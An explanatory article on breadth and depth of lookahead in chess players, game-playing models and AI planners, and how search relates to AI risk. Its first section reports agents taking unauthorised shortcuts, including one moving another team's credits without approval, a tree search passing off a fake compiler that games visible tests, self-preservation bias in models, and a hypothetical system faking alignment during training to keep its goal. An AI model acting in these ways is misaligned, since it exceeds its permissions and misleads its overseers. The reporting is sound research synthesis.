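# Breadth and depth of lookahead in human and artificial planners, and what they imply for the risk from AI agents

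## What are breadth and depth of lookahead, and why might they matter for AI risk?

Lookahead means working out what would follow from an action before taking it. A chess player does it when she checks how her opponent could answer a move, and a route-planning program does it when it simulates a delivery round before the van leaves the depot. Breadth is the number of alternative actions a planner considers at each choice, and depth is the number of steps ahead it considers. Both take time, so a planner with limited time has to give up some of one to get more of the other. Psychologists have studied this trade-off in chess players since the 1940s, and since 2024 researchers have begun to measure it in neural networks. The trade-off may matter for AI safety because an agent that chooses actions by looking ahead can choose a harmful plan only if its search reaches that plan, and breadth and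 depth strongly influence which plans it reaches.

### A trip drawn as a tree

Suppose a woman is travelling to a wedding in another town. She can take the train, the coach or her car. If she takes the train, she then has to choose between a taxi and a bus at the far station. If she drives, she has to choose between a car park beside the church and free parking a mile away. We can draw her home as a point, each choice as a line, and each situation a choice leads to as a new point. The result is a search tree, the branching set of possible future action sequences that start from the present state. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) calls it a decision tree and describes search through such trees as the dominant framework for modelling how people plan.

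The wedding guest considers the train, the coach and the car, but never thinks of hitchhiking. The actions she considers, out of all those available, are her candidates, so her breadth at the first choice is three. If she thinks as far as the taxi and the bus, her depth is two. She might drop the coach at once because it leaves at five in the morning. Dropping a branch without exploring it further is called pruning. For the branches she keeps, she needs an evaluation function, a quick way to estimate how good each arrival would be without imagining the rest of the day. She might also notice that the last train home leaves before the dinner, so the cheap train ticket would mean paying for a hotel room. She then has to count this against the train. Carrying the value of later states back to the first action is called backup. Without it, a planner's first choice would not reflect anything it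 found by looking ahead.

In a two-player game, each step is a ply, one move by one player. Researchers measure breadth and depth in different ways. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), for example, counts breadth only at the first ply and defines depth as the length of the longest line.

### Why no planner can have everything

A planner that considers b options at each of d steps has bᵈ lines to examine. Over four steps, 30 options per step give 30⁴ = 810,000 lines, while three options give 81. A planner that can examine 810,000 lines can look twelve steps ahead instead of four if it cuts its options from 30 to three at every step, since 3¹² is 531,441.

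A typical chess position has about thirty legal moves. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) used this figure to show that perfect play by calculation was hopeless. One move by each side gives about a thousand possible sequences of moves, and a forty-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked a million sequences a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Even a search that stopped after three moves by each side would have to evaluate about a billion positions.

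Shannon used "type A" for a program that examines every line to a fixed depth, and he expected such a program to be slow and weak. His type B program would follow forcing lines further, stop only at settled positions, and skip moves not worth exploring. It would consider every first move but only the more forceful replies, and become more selective with each further move, so its search tree would branch widely at the top and narrowly below.

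Selection of this kind can miss a winning line by pruning a good move or by not looking far enough ahead. Shannon warned that the screening must not throw out moves "which merely look bad at first sight", such as leaving a piece where the opponent can take it, because some of these are very strong. A machine of his design would readily sacrifice its queen for a later checkmate, but only if the checkmate fell within its computing limits. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment in which people also pruned their options. The best route through a series of choices required accepting large early losses to reach later gains, and participants planned along several branches but cut off the unpromising ones.

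### How a later state changes the first move

A two-ply tree is small enough to work out by hand. In this example, material starts level, and White's score is White's lead in material, using Shannon's values of 9 for a queen and 1 for a pawn. White can either take a pawn with the queen or make a quiet move, and Black has two replies to each.

| White's first move | Score after one ply | Scores after Black's reply | Backed-up value |
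|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | +1 | −8 if Black takes the queen; +1 otherwise | −8 |
| Quiet move | 0 | −1 if Black takes a pawn; 0 otherwise | −1 |

A planner that stops after one ply takes the pawn, because +1 beats 0. At two plies it must also account for Black's reply, and it usually assumes Black will pick whatever is worst for White. Each of White's moves therefore gets the lowest score in its row, which is −8 for taking the pawn and −1 for the quiet move, so White plays the quiet move. This method, called minimax backup, passes the minimum score back up the tree where the opponent moves and the maximum where the planner moves. In Shannon's own illustration, White has three moves with three replies each. The minima are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. Where there is no opponent, as with the wedding, the planner carries back the value of its own best continuation.

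The −1 in the table may also be wrong. If White could win the pawn back on the third ply, the quiet move would lose nothing. To avoid such errors, Shannon proposed applying the evaluation function only to positions with no exchange under way.

Most good planners search some branches more deeply than others. Best-first search begins with a few candidate moves, scores each resulting state with the evaluation function, and extends the best-looking line by one step. It then backs up the new scores and picks the best-looking line again. If the current line's value falls below another's, the search switches to that other line. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a model of human play in four-in-a-row, a larger relative of tic-tac-toe, that works this way and also prunes low-scoring branches. Such a tree may be six plies deep in one place and one ply deep in another, so a single figure for depth is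 an incomplete description. A fuller description is the planner's search profile, which is its combination of breadth, depth, pruning, evaluation, backup and stopping rule.

### Instrumental strategies

An instrumental strategy is a course of action chosen because it helps to reach some further goal. Working for a salary is a harmless example, while robbing a bank is a harmful one. Both bring in money, which helps with almost any goal.

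The instrumental convergence thesis generalises from this. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that some intermediate aims, including staying in operation and acquiring resources, would help agents with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Even a machine that only fetches coffee has a reason to keep itself running until it has done so.

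Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the instrumental convergence thesis claims both that certain things would help with many goals and that many agents will pursue those things. He grants that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems about power-seeking establish it. His distinction between the thesis's two claims is sound, and search matters for the step from the first to the second. Bostrom made that step partly by arguing that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons they have.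 An agent that plans recognises such a reason by finding a line in its search tree that reaches the goal through getting money or continuing to operate.

Recent experiments give some support to treating the thesis as conditional. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) followed one small language model through training that rewarded it for answers a program could check. At each stage, the model was given the same 76 test scenarios, on topics such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour. The share of answers with instrumental reasoning rose from 25% to 46% and then fell to 12%, so more training towards an objective did not steadily produce more instrumental reasoning in this model. The two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at the peak, against 88% at the end, which makes the height of the peak less certain than the later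 fall.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested the actions of ten models, rather than their answers, on seven simulated office tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that, in most versions, broke the rules. In one task, the agent had to keep a cloud service running although its team's budget was too small. It could scale services down and ask for an extension, or move credits from another team without the required approval. Across all tasks, the agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

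### Four stages between search and harm

For an agent to carry out a harmful strategy as a result of looking ahead, four things have to happen. Take the agent with the budget shortfall. Moving the other team's credits has to be proposed, that is, it has to come up as a candidate. The agent has to follow that line far enough to reach its payoff, the service staying up. It has to value the outcome highly, with little or nothing subtracted for the broken rule, and back that value up to the first action. Then it has to choose the transfer over whatever else it has considered, such as reporting the shortfall. As probabilities:

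P(harm through lookahead) = P(proposed) × P(followed, if proposed) × P(valued, if followed) × P(chosen, if valued)

The equation only splits risk into four factors, and nobody has measured them, but it shows why more breadth need not mean more risk. If a planner on a fixed budget searches more broadly, and this doubles the first factor and halves the second, the product does not change.

Breadth and pruning act mainly on the first stage. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues judged 83 of the 86 cases to be real shortcuts in pursuit of the task, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first. This may mean that the agents considered the shortcut only after the official route had failed, but this is an inference, because the experimenters recorded what the agents did and had no measure of which options they considered.

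Depth affects the second stage, and some strategies need more of it than others. The credit transfer has an immediate benefit. Other strategies do not, and *MONA* (2025) defines these as multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers would not want, and it is multi-step when at least two of the steps are jointly necessary but individually insufficient. A myopic planner, which considers only the immediate results of each action, has no reason to take the first of those steps. Ngo and colleagues describe a more worrying hypothetical case, in which a system's goal differs from the one its trainers reward. If the system plans myopically, it acts on its own goal during training, and training changes that goal. If it plans over a long horizon, it behaves as the trainers wish until training ends, which lets it keep its goal and act on it afterwards.

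At the third stage, the choice of plan depends on how outcomes are evaluated. Thorstad needs no further search to know that a bank holds money, and he rejects robbing it because of what he counts against robbery. A search that scores outcomes with a faulty measure lacks that protection. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), powerful optimisation is indifferent to human intent, and because a search selects candidates by an evaluation signal, it can exploit flaws in that signal.

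The fourth stage is a comparison, so the alternatives matter as much as the harmful option. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official route, the agents took shortcuts in 37 of 210 runs, up from 4. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. When the official route was blocked in the budget task, the model GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team, although it could have reported the problem instead. GPT-5.5 reported the remaining shortfall and left the task unfinished.

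This way of looking at risk is a proposal that draws on the psychology of planning, computer game-playing and AI safety, and it does not belong to an established field. It also leaves out harm that involves no lookahead. A system can repeat an action that past training rewarded, much as people act from habit. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, and they note that learned associations or unclear instructions can also produce an action that looks instrumental.

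No published experiment appears to vary breadth and depth separately and count the harmful strategies that result. The closest is *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which had AI agents write large programs and compared a branching tree search with two methods that refine a single chain of versions. The agents could see one set of tests. A hidden set checked whether the same features worked in combination, and the gap between the two scores measured reward hacking. In one run, the tree search produced a real compiler, a program that translates code for a machine to run, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a fake that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, passing 97% of them and 0% of the hidden ones. It selected the fake because it ranked candidates by their visible score. But the tree search was not consistently worse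 than the other methods. With one coding agent it had the largest gap of the three, with another it had the best hidden-test score, and with a third all three methods had large, nearly equal gaps. The methods also differed in ways other than breadth, such as whether they kept the best version so far or the last one, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of breadth.

Other experiments have varied how much a model reasons before it answers, with conflicting results. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), the share of responses in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 expressed willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), more reasoning reduced the bias towards self-preservation, and in one comparison removing the reasoning raised it from 41.6% to 85.6%. Both studies measured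 what models wrote about such choices, not what they did. Neither result separates breadth from depth, because longer reasoning can contain more alternatives, longer chains of consequences, or repetitions of the same few thoughts.

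## Do stronger chess players search deeper, wider or both?

Stronger chess players look somewhat further ahead than weaker ones, and in hard positions the gap can be large. They usually consider no more first moves than weaker players do, and often fewer. Psychologists took almost sixty years to reach this conclusion, partly because the first study of the question mainly compared excellent players with very good ones.

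### De Groot's grandmasters

In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published a study in which he took notes as chess players thought aloud while choosing a move in an unfamiliar position. A researcher can use such notes to reconstruct the part of the search tree that the player mentioned, then count the different first moves, the positions reached and the plies in each line. The notes also show when a player returns to a first move. Some players return to it immediately and search further, while others look at something else in between.

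Most of de Groot's figures come from one position, known as position A. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, tabulated them for five world-class grandmasters and five experts, the grade just below master. On average, the grandmasters considered 4.2 first moves and the experts 3.4. The grandmasters reached 35 positions and the experts 31, and their deepest lines were 6.8 and 6.6 plies long. The grandmasters returned immediately to the same first move 1.8 times, and the experts 2.0 times. Yet the grandmasters' chosen moves averaged 4.8 on a scale from 0 (losing) to 5 (winning), while the experts' averaged 2.6. The grandmasters also decided sooner, in 9.6 minutes against 12.8, and spent less time familiarising themselves with the position before they began to search.

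De Groot concluded that perception was a key part of chess skill, because years of practice let a grandmaster quickly see what matters in a position. Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (2003) repeats de Groot's remark that the world champion Max Euwe understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

De Groot's study cannot show that masters and beginners search alike, because he had usable records on position A from only two players below expert level. His result is nonetheless easy to misquote as showing that skill makes no difference to search. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, note that most of his analyses compared grandmasters with candidate masters. The Elo scale used for chess ratings has an average of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200,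 and a player 200 points stronger than the opponent has about a 76% chance of winning. Candidate masters are about 600 points above the average player, but specialists' summaries often leave out how strong they are. Gobet's 1998 abstract describes the finding as covering "players of various levels of skill", and Campitelli (2003), in *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise*, calls the weaker group "intermediate players", which a reader could take to mean ordinary club players.

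### Recognition or search

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon built a theory on de Groot's conclusion. They proposed that a master has learned thousands of chunks, or familiar groups of pieces, many of which bring a plausible move to mind. When the master imagines playing that move, the new position contains new chunks, which suggest further moves. The master therefore recognizes candidate moves at every ply and can find a strong move by searching a small tree. The theory also explains why skilled players can rebuild a position almost perfectly from memory after seeing it for a few seconds.

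If strong players choose moves mainly by recognizing familiar patterns, they should play almost as well when they have little time to search. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon examined matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played four to eight members of a national team at once. He had much less time per move than in a tournament but played only slightly below his usual strength. After adding four more matches, Gobet put Kasparov's median performance at a rating of 2682. Ratings above 2500 generally belong to grandmasters.

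Dennis Holding, the main critic of this view, thought that skill depended on search, evaluation of the positions reached, and general knowledge of the game. He argued that de Groot had tested too few players to detect a difference in depth, and he cited later studies that found one. He and Reynolds had also shown random positions to players ranging from novices to experts. Skill made no difference to how well the players remembered the positions after a few seconds, but it did predict how well they searched them for the best move. If stronger players search better even when they recognise nothing in a position, recognition cannot be their whole advantage.

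Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, replied that Holding had misread Chase and Simon's theory. They argued that players recognise patterns in every position they imagine, so a memory test on the starting position leaves out most of the recognition that guides their search. They accepted that Chase and Simon had underestimated the size of chunks and how quickly players store them in memory, and revised the theory so that common chunks could grow into larger structures called templates. They also objected that Holding never explained how a master picks the few lines worth searching.

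This is a fair objection, but the revised theory is hard to test with figures on depth alone. Gobet explains that chunks and templates lengthen search by supplying moves quickly, but shorten it by letting the player judge a position without further calculation. The theory would therefore fit whether a master searched more or less than a weaker player.

Experiments on thinking time have not settled the argument between search and recognition either. Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a computer to count blunders by top grandmasters, generally defined as moves at least a pawn and a half worse than the best one. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, with about three minutes a move, and 6.85 in rapid games, with less than thirty seconds. Chabris and Hearst took the increase as evidence for search. Gobet replied that cutting the time sixfold had raised blunders by only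 36.5%, which he thought supported recognition at least as well.

His answer overlooks how little depth a player loses when thinking time is cut sixfold. Lines multiply with every ply, so a player who considers three moves at each one would lose only about 1.6 plies (log 6 ÷ log 3). Even someone who relied entirely on search might therefore make only a few more blunders. Gobet himself admits that nobody can say whether the increase is large without knowing how often weaker players blunder.

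### Studies with weaker players

Charness (1981) tested players rated from 1284 to 2004 and gave them ten minutes per position. Average search depth rose by about half a ply for every 200 rating points, and the depth of the deepest line rose by about 1.5 plies. Because de Groot had found almost no difference in depth among stronger players, Charness suggested that depth stops increasing at around expert level.

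Saariluoma (1990) found that the strongest players searched fewer positions, and less deeply, than players just below them. Given up to ten minutes on tactical problems, players rated around 2200 examined 52 positions to an average depth of 5.1 moves, while an international master and a grandmaster examined 23 positions to an average depth of 3.6. Gobet suggests that ambitious players first learn which moves go with which patterns, which speeds up their search, and only later learn to judge positions at sight, which lets them stop searching sooner.

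Gobet also repeated de Groot's experiment on position A with 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four levels.

| Level (Elo) | First moves | Positions examined | Average depth (plies) | Deepest line (plies) | Move quality (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters (2200–2450) | 3.2 | 58 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| Experts (2000–2200) | 4.8 | 58 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 3.3 |
| Class A (1800–2000) | 6.5 | 57 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 2.3 |
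| Class B (1600–1800) | 4.8 | 34 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 2.5 |

Average depth rose by about 0.6 plies per 200 rating points, close to what Charness had found. The number of positions searched and the length of the deepest line did not differ reliably between skill levels. A single deep line can be a sign that a player evaluates positions poorly. The longest line, 23 plies, came from a class A player, and Gobet thinks he went on because he could not judge the positions along the way and had to reach a very simple endgame before he knew who was winning.

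Given these figures, de Groot could easily have missed a real difference. His grandmasters and experts were roughly 400 points apart, so Gobet's slope implies a gap of about 1.2 plies in average depth. Among players of the same level, average depth had a standard deviation of about two plies. With five players in each group, the standard error of the difference is 2 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 1.3 plies, slightly more than the gap itself. Holding's estimate from de Groot's records put the grandmasters at 5.4 plies and the experts at 4.8, a difference compatible both with no effect and with the effect Gobet found.

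Search depth explains only part of why stronger players choose better moves. In Gobet's data, rating accounted for 29.2% of the variation in move quality. It still accounted for 17.6% after he controlled for average depth, deepest line and number of positions, so something besides the amount of search was improving the moves. Recognition is a likely candidate, although Gobet did not measure it directly.

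### Harder positions

Position A may also have been too easy. A player who can judge the final positions needs to look no more than nine plies ahead to see that White is winning, so a grandmaster has little reason to look further. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) therefore used complex positions in *Adaptive expert decision making*. They found that depth, speed of search and the number of positions considered all rose strongly with skill. The figures for strong masters were sometimes ten times those in earlier studies.

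Campitelli's thesis describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Only four players took part, each spending up to thirty minutes on each of three positions: de Groot's position C, an endgame and a middlegame. On average the grandmaster examined 370 positions, the international master 405, the expert 153 and the class B player 88. The table gives each player's average depth in plies.

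| Player (Elo) | Position C | Endgame | Middlegame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster (2550) | 4.8 | 8.5 | 19.0 |
| International master (2500) | 7.3 | 7.9 | 16.3 |
| Expert (2100) | 4.6 | 10.2 | 7.2 |
| Class B (1750) | 3.0 | 2.7 | no data |

From these results Campitelli calculated that average depth rises by 2.4 plies per 200 rating points, about four times Gobet's estimate. The calculation uses an average of 13.8 plies for the grandmaster, but the grandmaster's three figures average 10.8, which lowers the slope to about 2. Depth also didn't always rise with strength. In the endgame the expert searched deeper than either master, and across position C and the endgame together he searched about as deep as they did. The evidence that depth keeps rising above expert level comes almost entirely from the middlegame. Both masters examined many more positions than the expert and the class B player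 every time, a more consistent result than the one for depth.

The same four players also had ten seconds to find the first move in each of 49 tactical problems. The grandmaster solved 23, the international master 18, the expert four and the class B player two, so the players who searched most when they had half an hour also did best here. Ten seconds leaves little time to search, so the masters' advantage on these problems must come largely from recognition.

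Campitelli and Gobet concluded that experts rely mostly on recognition in simple positions or when time is short, and search extensively in complex positions when they have enough time. This would explain why Kasparov lost so little strength in simultaneous games, and why search depth hardly varied with skill on position A.

Other work on how players use their time fits this account. Russek and colleagues (2025) found that chess players think longer about a move when deep search offers more benefit over shallow search. *Adaptive decision making in the wild* found that winners played more of the best moves than their opponents in highly critical positions, but that both were similarly accurate in less critical ones. Neither result shows how deep the players looked, but an adaptive player would think longer where calculation is more useful.

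But complexity cannot explain everything. On position C, one of de Groot's two grandmasters examined 25 positions in 7 minutes, and the other examined 45 in 15 minutes. Campitelli's grandmaster, given the same position and instructions, examined 310 in 30 minutes. Campitelli suspects that de Groot's players did not try as hard as they would have in a tournament. De Groot had to remind two of the five to imagine they were playing in a tournament, and he collected some of his records on board a ship.

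A larger replication also supported de Groot's overall conclusions, although its grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the other players. In *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011), Connors, Burns and Campitelli tested 22 players, from class A to grandmaster, on two positions. Skilled players can search far more than de Groot thought, but they do not do so in every position.

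### First moves and familiar ideas

Holding thought that strong players search wider as well as deeper, but the evidence on first moves is against him. Gobet's masters considered 3.2 first moves on average, and his class A players 6.5. This was the only reliable difference between any two of his four skill levels. Both groups examined almost the same number of positions, so the masters examined more positions per first move. The masters also tended to return immediately to the move they had just examined, 4.9 times on average against 2.4 for class A players, who more often switched to another move and returned later. In Campitelli's endgame, the class B player considered 14 first moves, and the other three players considered between two and four. In position C, however, the grandmaster considered the most, with 13 against eight or nine for the others.

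But the number of first moves is only one measure of breadth. Campitelli points out that a grandmaster might choose a single first move and then explore dozens of replies and counter-replies to it. When he counted the branches in each player's whole tree, excluding repeated lines, the grandmaster and the international master averaged about 43 each, the expert 18 and the class B player about 20. By this measure, the two masters searched wider. The grandmaster averaged seven first moves and the international master and the expert about five each, so most of the masters' extra branches came from further down the tree.

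Knowing a type of position well can change how deeply and broadly a player searches. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), players solved problems from openings they specialised in and from openings they did not play. They searched more deeply and less broadly in their own openings, and performed about 200 rating points better. The study compared players of similar general skill, so the difference is hard to attribute to talent or a fixed style of thinking.

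Familiarity can also narrow a search too much. In what psychologists call the Einstellung effect, a familiar solution comes to mind and keeps a person from finding a better one. Saariluoma gave twelve chess players a series of problems that all ended in smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. He then gave them a problem that allowed the same checkmate but also had two shorter solutions, and ten of the twelve missed both.

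Saariluoma ran a further experiment, with two matched groups of six, to test whether the better solutions were too difficult for the players. One group saw problems with both a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one, and only 11% of its answers were the better solution. For the other group, he moved one piece so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and this group found the better one 69% of the time. This shows that the players were able to find the better solutions, but usually missed them because a familiar one was available.

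Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), measured how much a familiar but inferior solution impairs strong players' performance. When one was available, experts performed at about the level of players three standard deviations, or some 600 rating points, weaker. The effect shrank as skill increased. The experiments suggest that the ability to search deeply does not help a planner of any kind with a line it never considers.

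### What thinking aloud leaves out

Nearly all the figures on depth and breadth come from what players said, and a player may see a move without mentioning it. One expert in Gobet's study proposed moving a rook to protect a knight, said he would see what his opponent did, and went on to another move. Gobet's method scores this as a line one ply long. The player may have looked no further, or he may have seen at a glance that the move was safe. The problem is worst for the processes most important to the recognition theory, chunks and templates, because players can't consciously inspect them, according to Chassy and Gobet. If masters recognise more than they can report, the search trees reconstructed from their reports are smaller than the ones they use.

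Recording methods and effort also affect the numbers. De Groot took notes by hand, while Gobet and Campitelli used tape recorders. Gobet inferred from the earlier studies that people can search perhaps eight positions a minute at most, but Campitelli's two masters averaged 12 and 13.5. Connors and colleagues also found that players now search substantially faster than those in previous studies. The apparent limit probably came from the tasks and how the players approached them.

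Eye movements offer a check that does not depend on what players say. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The mechanisms and boundary conditions of the Einstellung effect in chess*, tracked the eyes of experts and novices as they worked on problems with a familiar solution. But a player can look at a square without calculating a move there, so eye movements alone cannot measure depth. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023) attributes the lack of good estimates of depth to the complexity of chess, and instead fits a model of search to people's moves in a simpler board game.

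## How can planning depth be estimated from moves alone?

Psychologists can estimate how far ahead people look in a game without asking them. They write a program that chooses moves by searching, adjust it until it tends to make the same moves as a particular person, and then measure how deep the adjusted program searches. This method gives good evidence that people search deeper as they get better at a game, but weaker evidence about the exact number of steps and little about breadth.

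### A game between chess and laboratory puzzles

The main example of this method is *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, by Bas van Opheusden and colleagues. They needed a game that rewards looking far ahead but is easier to model than chess. Many laboratory tasks are too simple. In the most influential one, according to Kuperwajs and colleagues, people make only two choices in a row, so they can't plan more than two steps ahead.

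The team chose four-in-a-row, played on a board of four rows and nine columns. Two players take turns putting a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line in any direction wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, far too many for anyone to work through. Researchers have since used the game to test language models.

### How the model picks a move

The model's evaluation function counts patterns on the board. It looks for two pieces side by side, two pieces with a gap, three pieces with the fourth square free, and a finished four. Each type of pattern i has a weight wᵢ, and the value of a position for Black is:

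V = Σ wᵢ × (Black's patterns of type i − White's patterns of type i) + centre score + noise

The centre score favours the player whose pieces are nearer the middle. Another constant multiplies the pattern scores of the player about to move, because that player can turn three in a row into a win immediately, while the other player's three can still be blocked.

The model then runs a best-first search. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, worth 2.3 and 1.8. The model extends the 2.3 move and finds three replies for White, which leave positions worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White would pick the first, so Black's move is now worth only 0.3, and the search switches to the 1.8 move. Whenever the model extends a line, it scores every legal move and prunes those that fall too far below the best one. After each extension, it stops with a fixed probability. If that were 1%, it would average about 100 extensions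 per move.

People make mistakes, so the model has to make them too. It adds a random amount to every score, and occasionally it plays a random move. Before each search it also picks some patterns at random, such as a particular three in a row, and ignores them throughout that search. As a result, it sometimes prunes a move that would win immediately, and human players miss such moves too.

### From moves to a depth

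The model has ten adjustable numbers: five weights, the constant for the player about to move, the pruning threshold, and the probabilities of stopping, overlooking a pattern and playing at random. For each person, the team looked for the settings that made that person's moves most probable. The computer estimates this probability by simulating moves from the same position and counting the tries needed to reproduce the person's move, because the model has too many random steps to calculate it directly. Settings that need two tries fit better than settings that need twenty. Fitting one person took about an hour on 20 processor cores.

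The team then ran each fitted model on the same 5,482 positions, ten times each, and averaged the length in plies of the best line in its tree, which is the sequence in which both players make their strongest moves according to the tree. Because every model runs on the same positions, players don't get a higher figure just for playing complicated games. But the figure describes a player's general settings, not how far that player looked on any particular move.

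Depth in this sense depends mostly on the stopping probability (correlation −0.87) and only slightly on the pruning threshold (−0.21). It roughly measures how much the model searches, in plies.

### Does the model resemble human play?

In games between 40 human players, the model predicted 40.8% of the moves that were not used to fit it, with up to 36 squares available on each move. Observers who knew the game watched short clips and judged whether humans or models were playing. They were right 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

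These checks still rely on moves, and a model can predict moves without working the way people do. The team therefore also compared the model with people's thinking times and eye movements. The size of the model's tree predicted how long people thought about a move, with an average correlation of 0.35, when the model could stop searching once its decision was unlikely to change. The team also tracked the eye movements of ten further players, and the squares they looked at matched the squares the model searched, with an average correlation of 0.54. Squares on the model's best line helped to predict where people looked, down to the seventh ply, with the strongest effect for the earliest plies.

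The eye-tracking result is encouraging, but it has the same weakness as in chess, because players can look at part of the board without calculating moves there. The thinking times add a different kind of support, because a player who only recognized patterns and didn't search a tree would have no reason to slow down where the model's tree is large.

The team also compared the model with 22 alternatives, made by removing parts, replacing them or adding new ones. Tree search, a pattern-based evaluation and some way of overlooking things were all essential for predicting people's choices. In one position, the model without tree search ranked a losing move highest, while the full model found a draw that depended on a forced sequence of ten moves. The link between strength and depth also held in every alternative for which the team could calculate it, so it doesn't depend on one detail of the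 design.

### What changes with practice

In the learning experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions. The team also analysed 1,000 randomly chosen users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. Another 30 people played with a time limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. The table converts each group's average trends to convenient units. Evaluation quality is the correlation between the fitted evaluation function and the true result of a position under perfect play.

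| Measure | Learning experiment, per session | Mobile players, per 20 games | Time limits, per 10 extra seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | +21.6 | +22.6 | −20 (not reliable) |
| Depth of best line (plies) | +0.26 | +0.22 | +0.42 |
| Patterns overlooked (percentage points) | −1.2 | −0.5 | +2.7 |
| Evaluation quality | −0.007 | +0.012 | +0.009 (not reliable) |

The average rating rose by 90 points between the first and last sessions of the learning experiment, enough for a player to expect to score about 63% against their earlier self. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper search and 46 to fewer oversights, with a loss of 6.6 from slightly worse evaluation. That leaves about 15 points unexplained, well within the standard error of 26 on the total. The standard errors on the two gains are 11 and 12, too large to conclude that fewer oversights mattered more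 than deeper search. Players also moved slightly faster in later sessions, so longer thinking can't explain the extra depth.

The mobile players also improved in depth and attention, but unlike the laboratory players, they got better at evaluation as well. They had started from a lower level, 0.48 in their first 20 games compared with 0.53 in the first laboratory session. The laboratory players may have had little left to learn about which patterns are valuable. Both groups played against programs built on a similar search model, so some of the improvement may be specific to beating that kind of opponent.

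Deeper search and better recognition may also be linked. The team showed board positions for ten seconds to 19 people who had completed the learning experiment and 19 newcomers, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. In one position, 16 of the 19 experienced players reproduced a three in a row, compared with eight of the newcomers. The team suggests that players who take in patterns more quickly can evaluate more positions per second, and so search deeper. This is close to what the recognition side of the chess dispute argued. Gobet, who belongs to that side, and Waters accept the main result in *Searching for answers* (2023), agreeing that players of this "relatively simple" game search deeper as their skill improves. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of patterns to matter more in chess and Go, where many useful patterns are hard to discover.

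### More time without better play

The team used the time limits to test whether the depth measure reflects how much people calculate. If it does, it should rise when people have longer to think, and it rose by about 0.6 plies between the 5-second and 20-second limits. But their play did not get stronger. A possible explanation from the fitted model is that people with more time also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit of searching deeper.

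The team gives no reason why people would overlook more when they have more time, which is odd. The estimates of depth and oversights also come from a single fit to the same moves, so the explanation has no independent support. The result is still a reason to be cautious about using depth to measure skill, because a planner that searches further but overlooks more may choose no better.

### Do people really look four to six steps ahead?

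The model fits individual players best with a depth of four to six plies. Van Opheusden and colleagues are cautious about this figure, which is higher than players informally report and higher than earlier studies found. They point out that the random errors in the model's scores add up along each line of moves, so the model plans the first few moves concretely and the later ones only loosely.

The stopping rule also inflates the estimate. The model stops at random, so it often keeps searching after its decision has settled, whereas people tend to stop when more thought is unlikely to help. Adding a rule that stops the search at that point lowered the estimated depth. The size of the drop depends on how settled the decision must be before the search stops, and that threshold can't be determined from moves alone. Stronger players came out as deeper searchers across a range of thresholds, so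 the method can rank players by depth with some confidence, even though their actual depths remain uncertain.

Research on first-time players gives another reason for doubt. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied 121 games, most of them relatives of tic-tac-toe with unfamiliar boards or rules. Their "Intuitive Gamer" model looks only one step ahead. It gives each legal move a score for the line it would build, the opponent's line it would block and its closeness to the centre:

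score = 2^(own line) + 2^(opponent's line blocked) + 2^(closeness to centre)

A move that builds a line of three gets 8 points, and one that builds a line of two gets 4. Blocking a line usually earns slightly fewer points than building one. The model then picks a move at random, with higher-scoring moves much more likely. If two moves differ only in that one builds a line of three and the other a line of two, the model is about 55 times as likely to pick the line of three.

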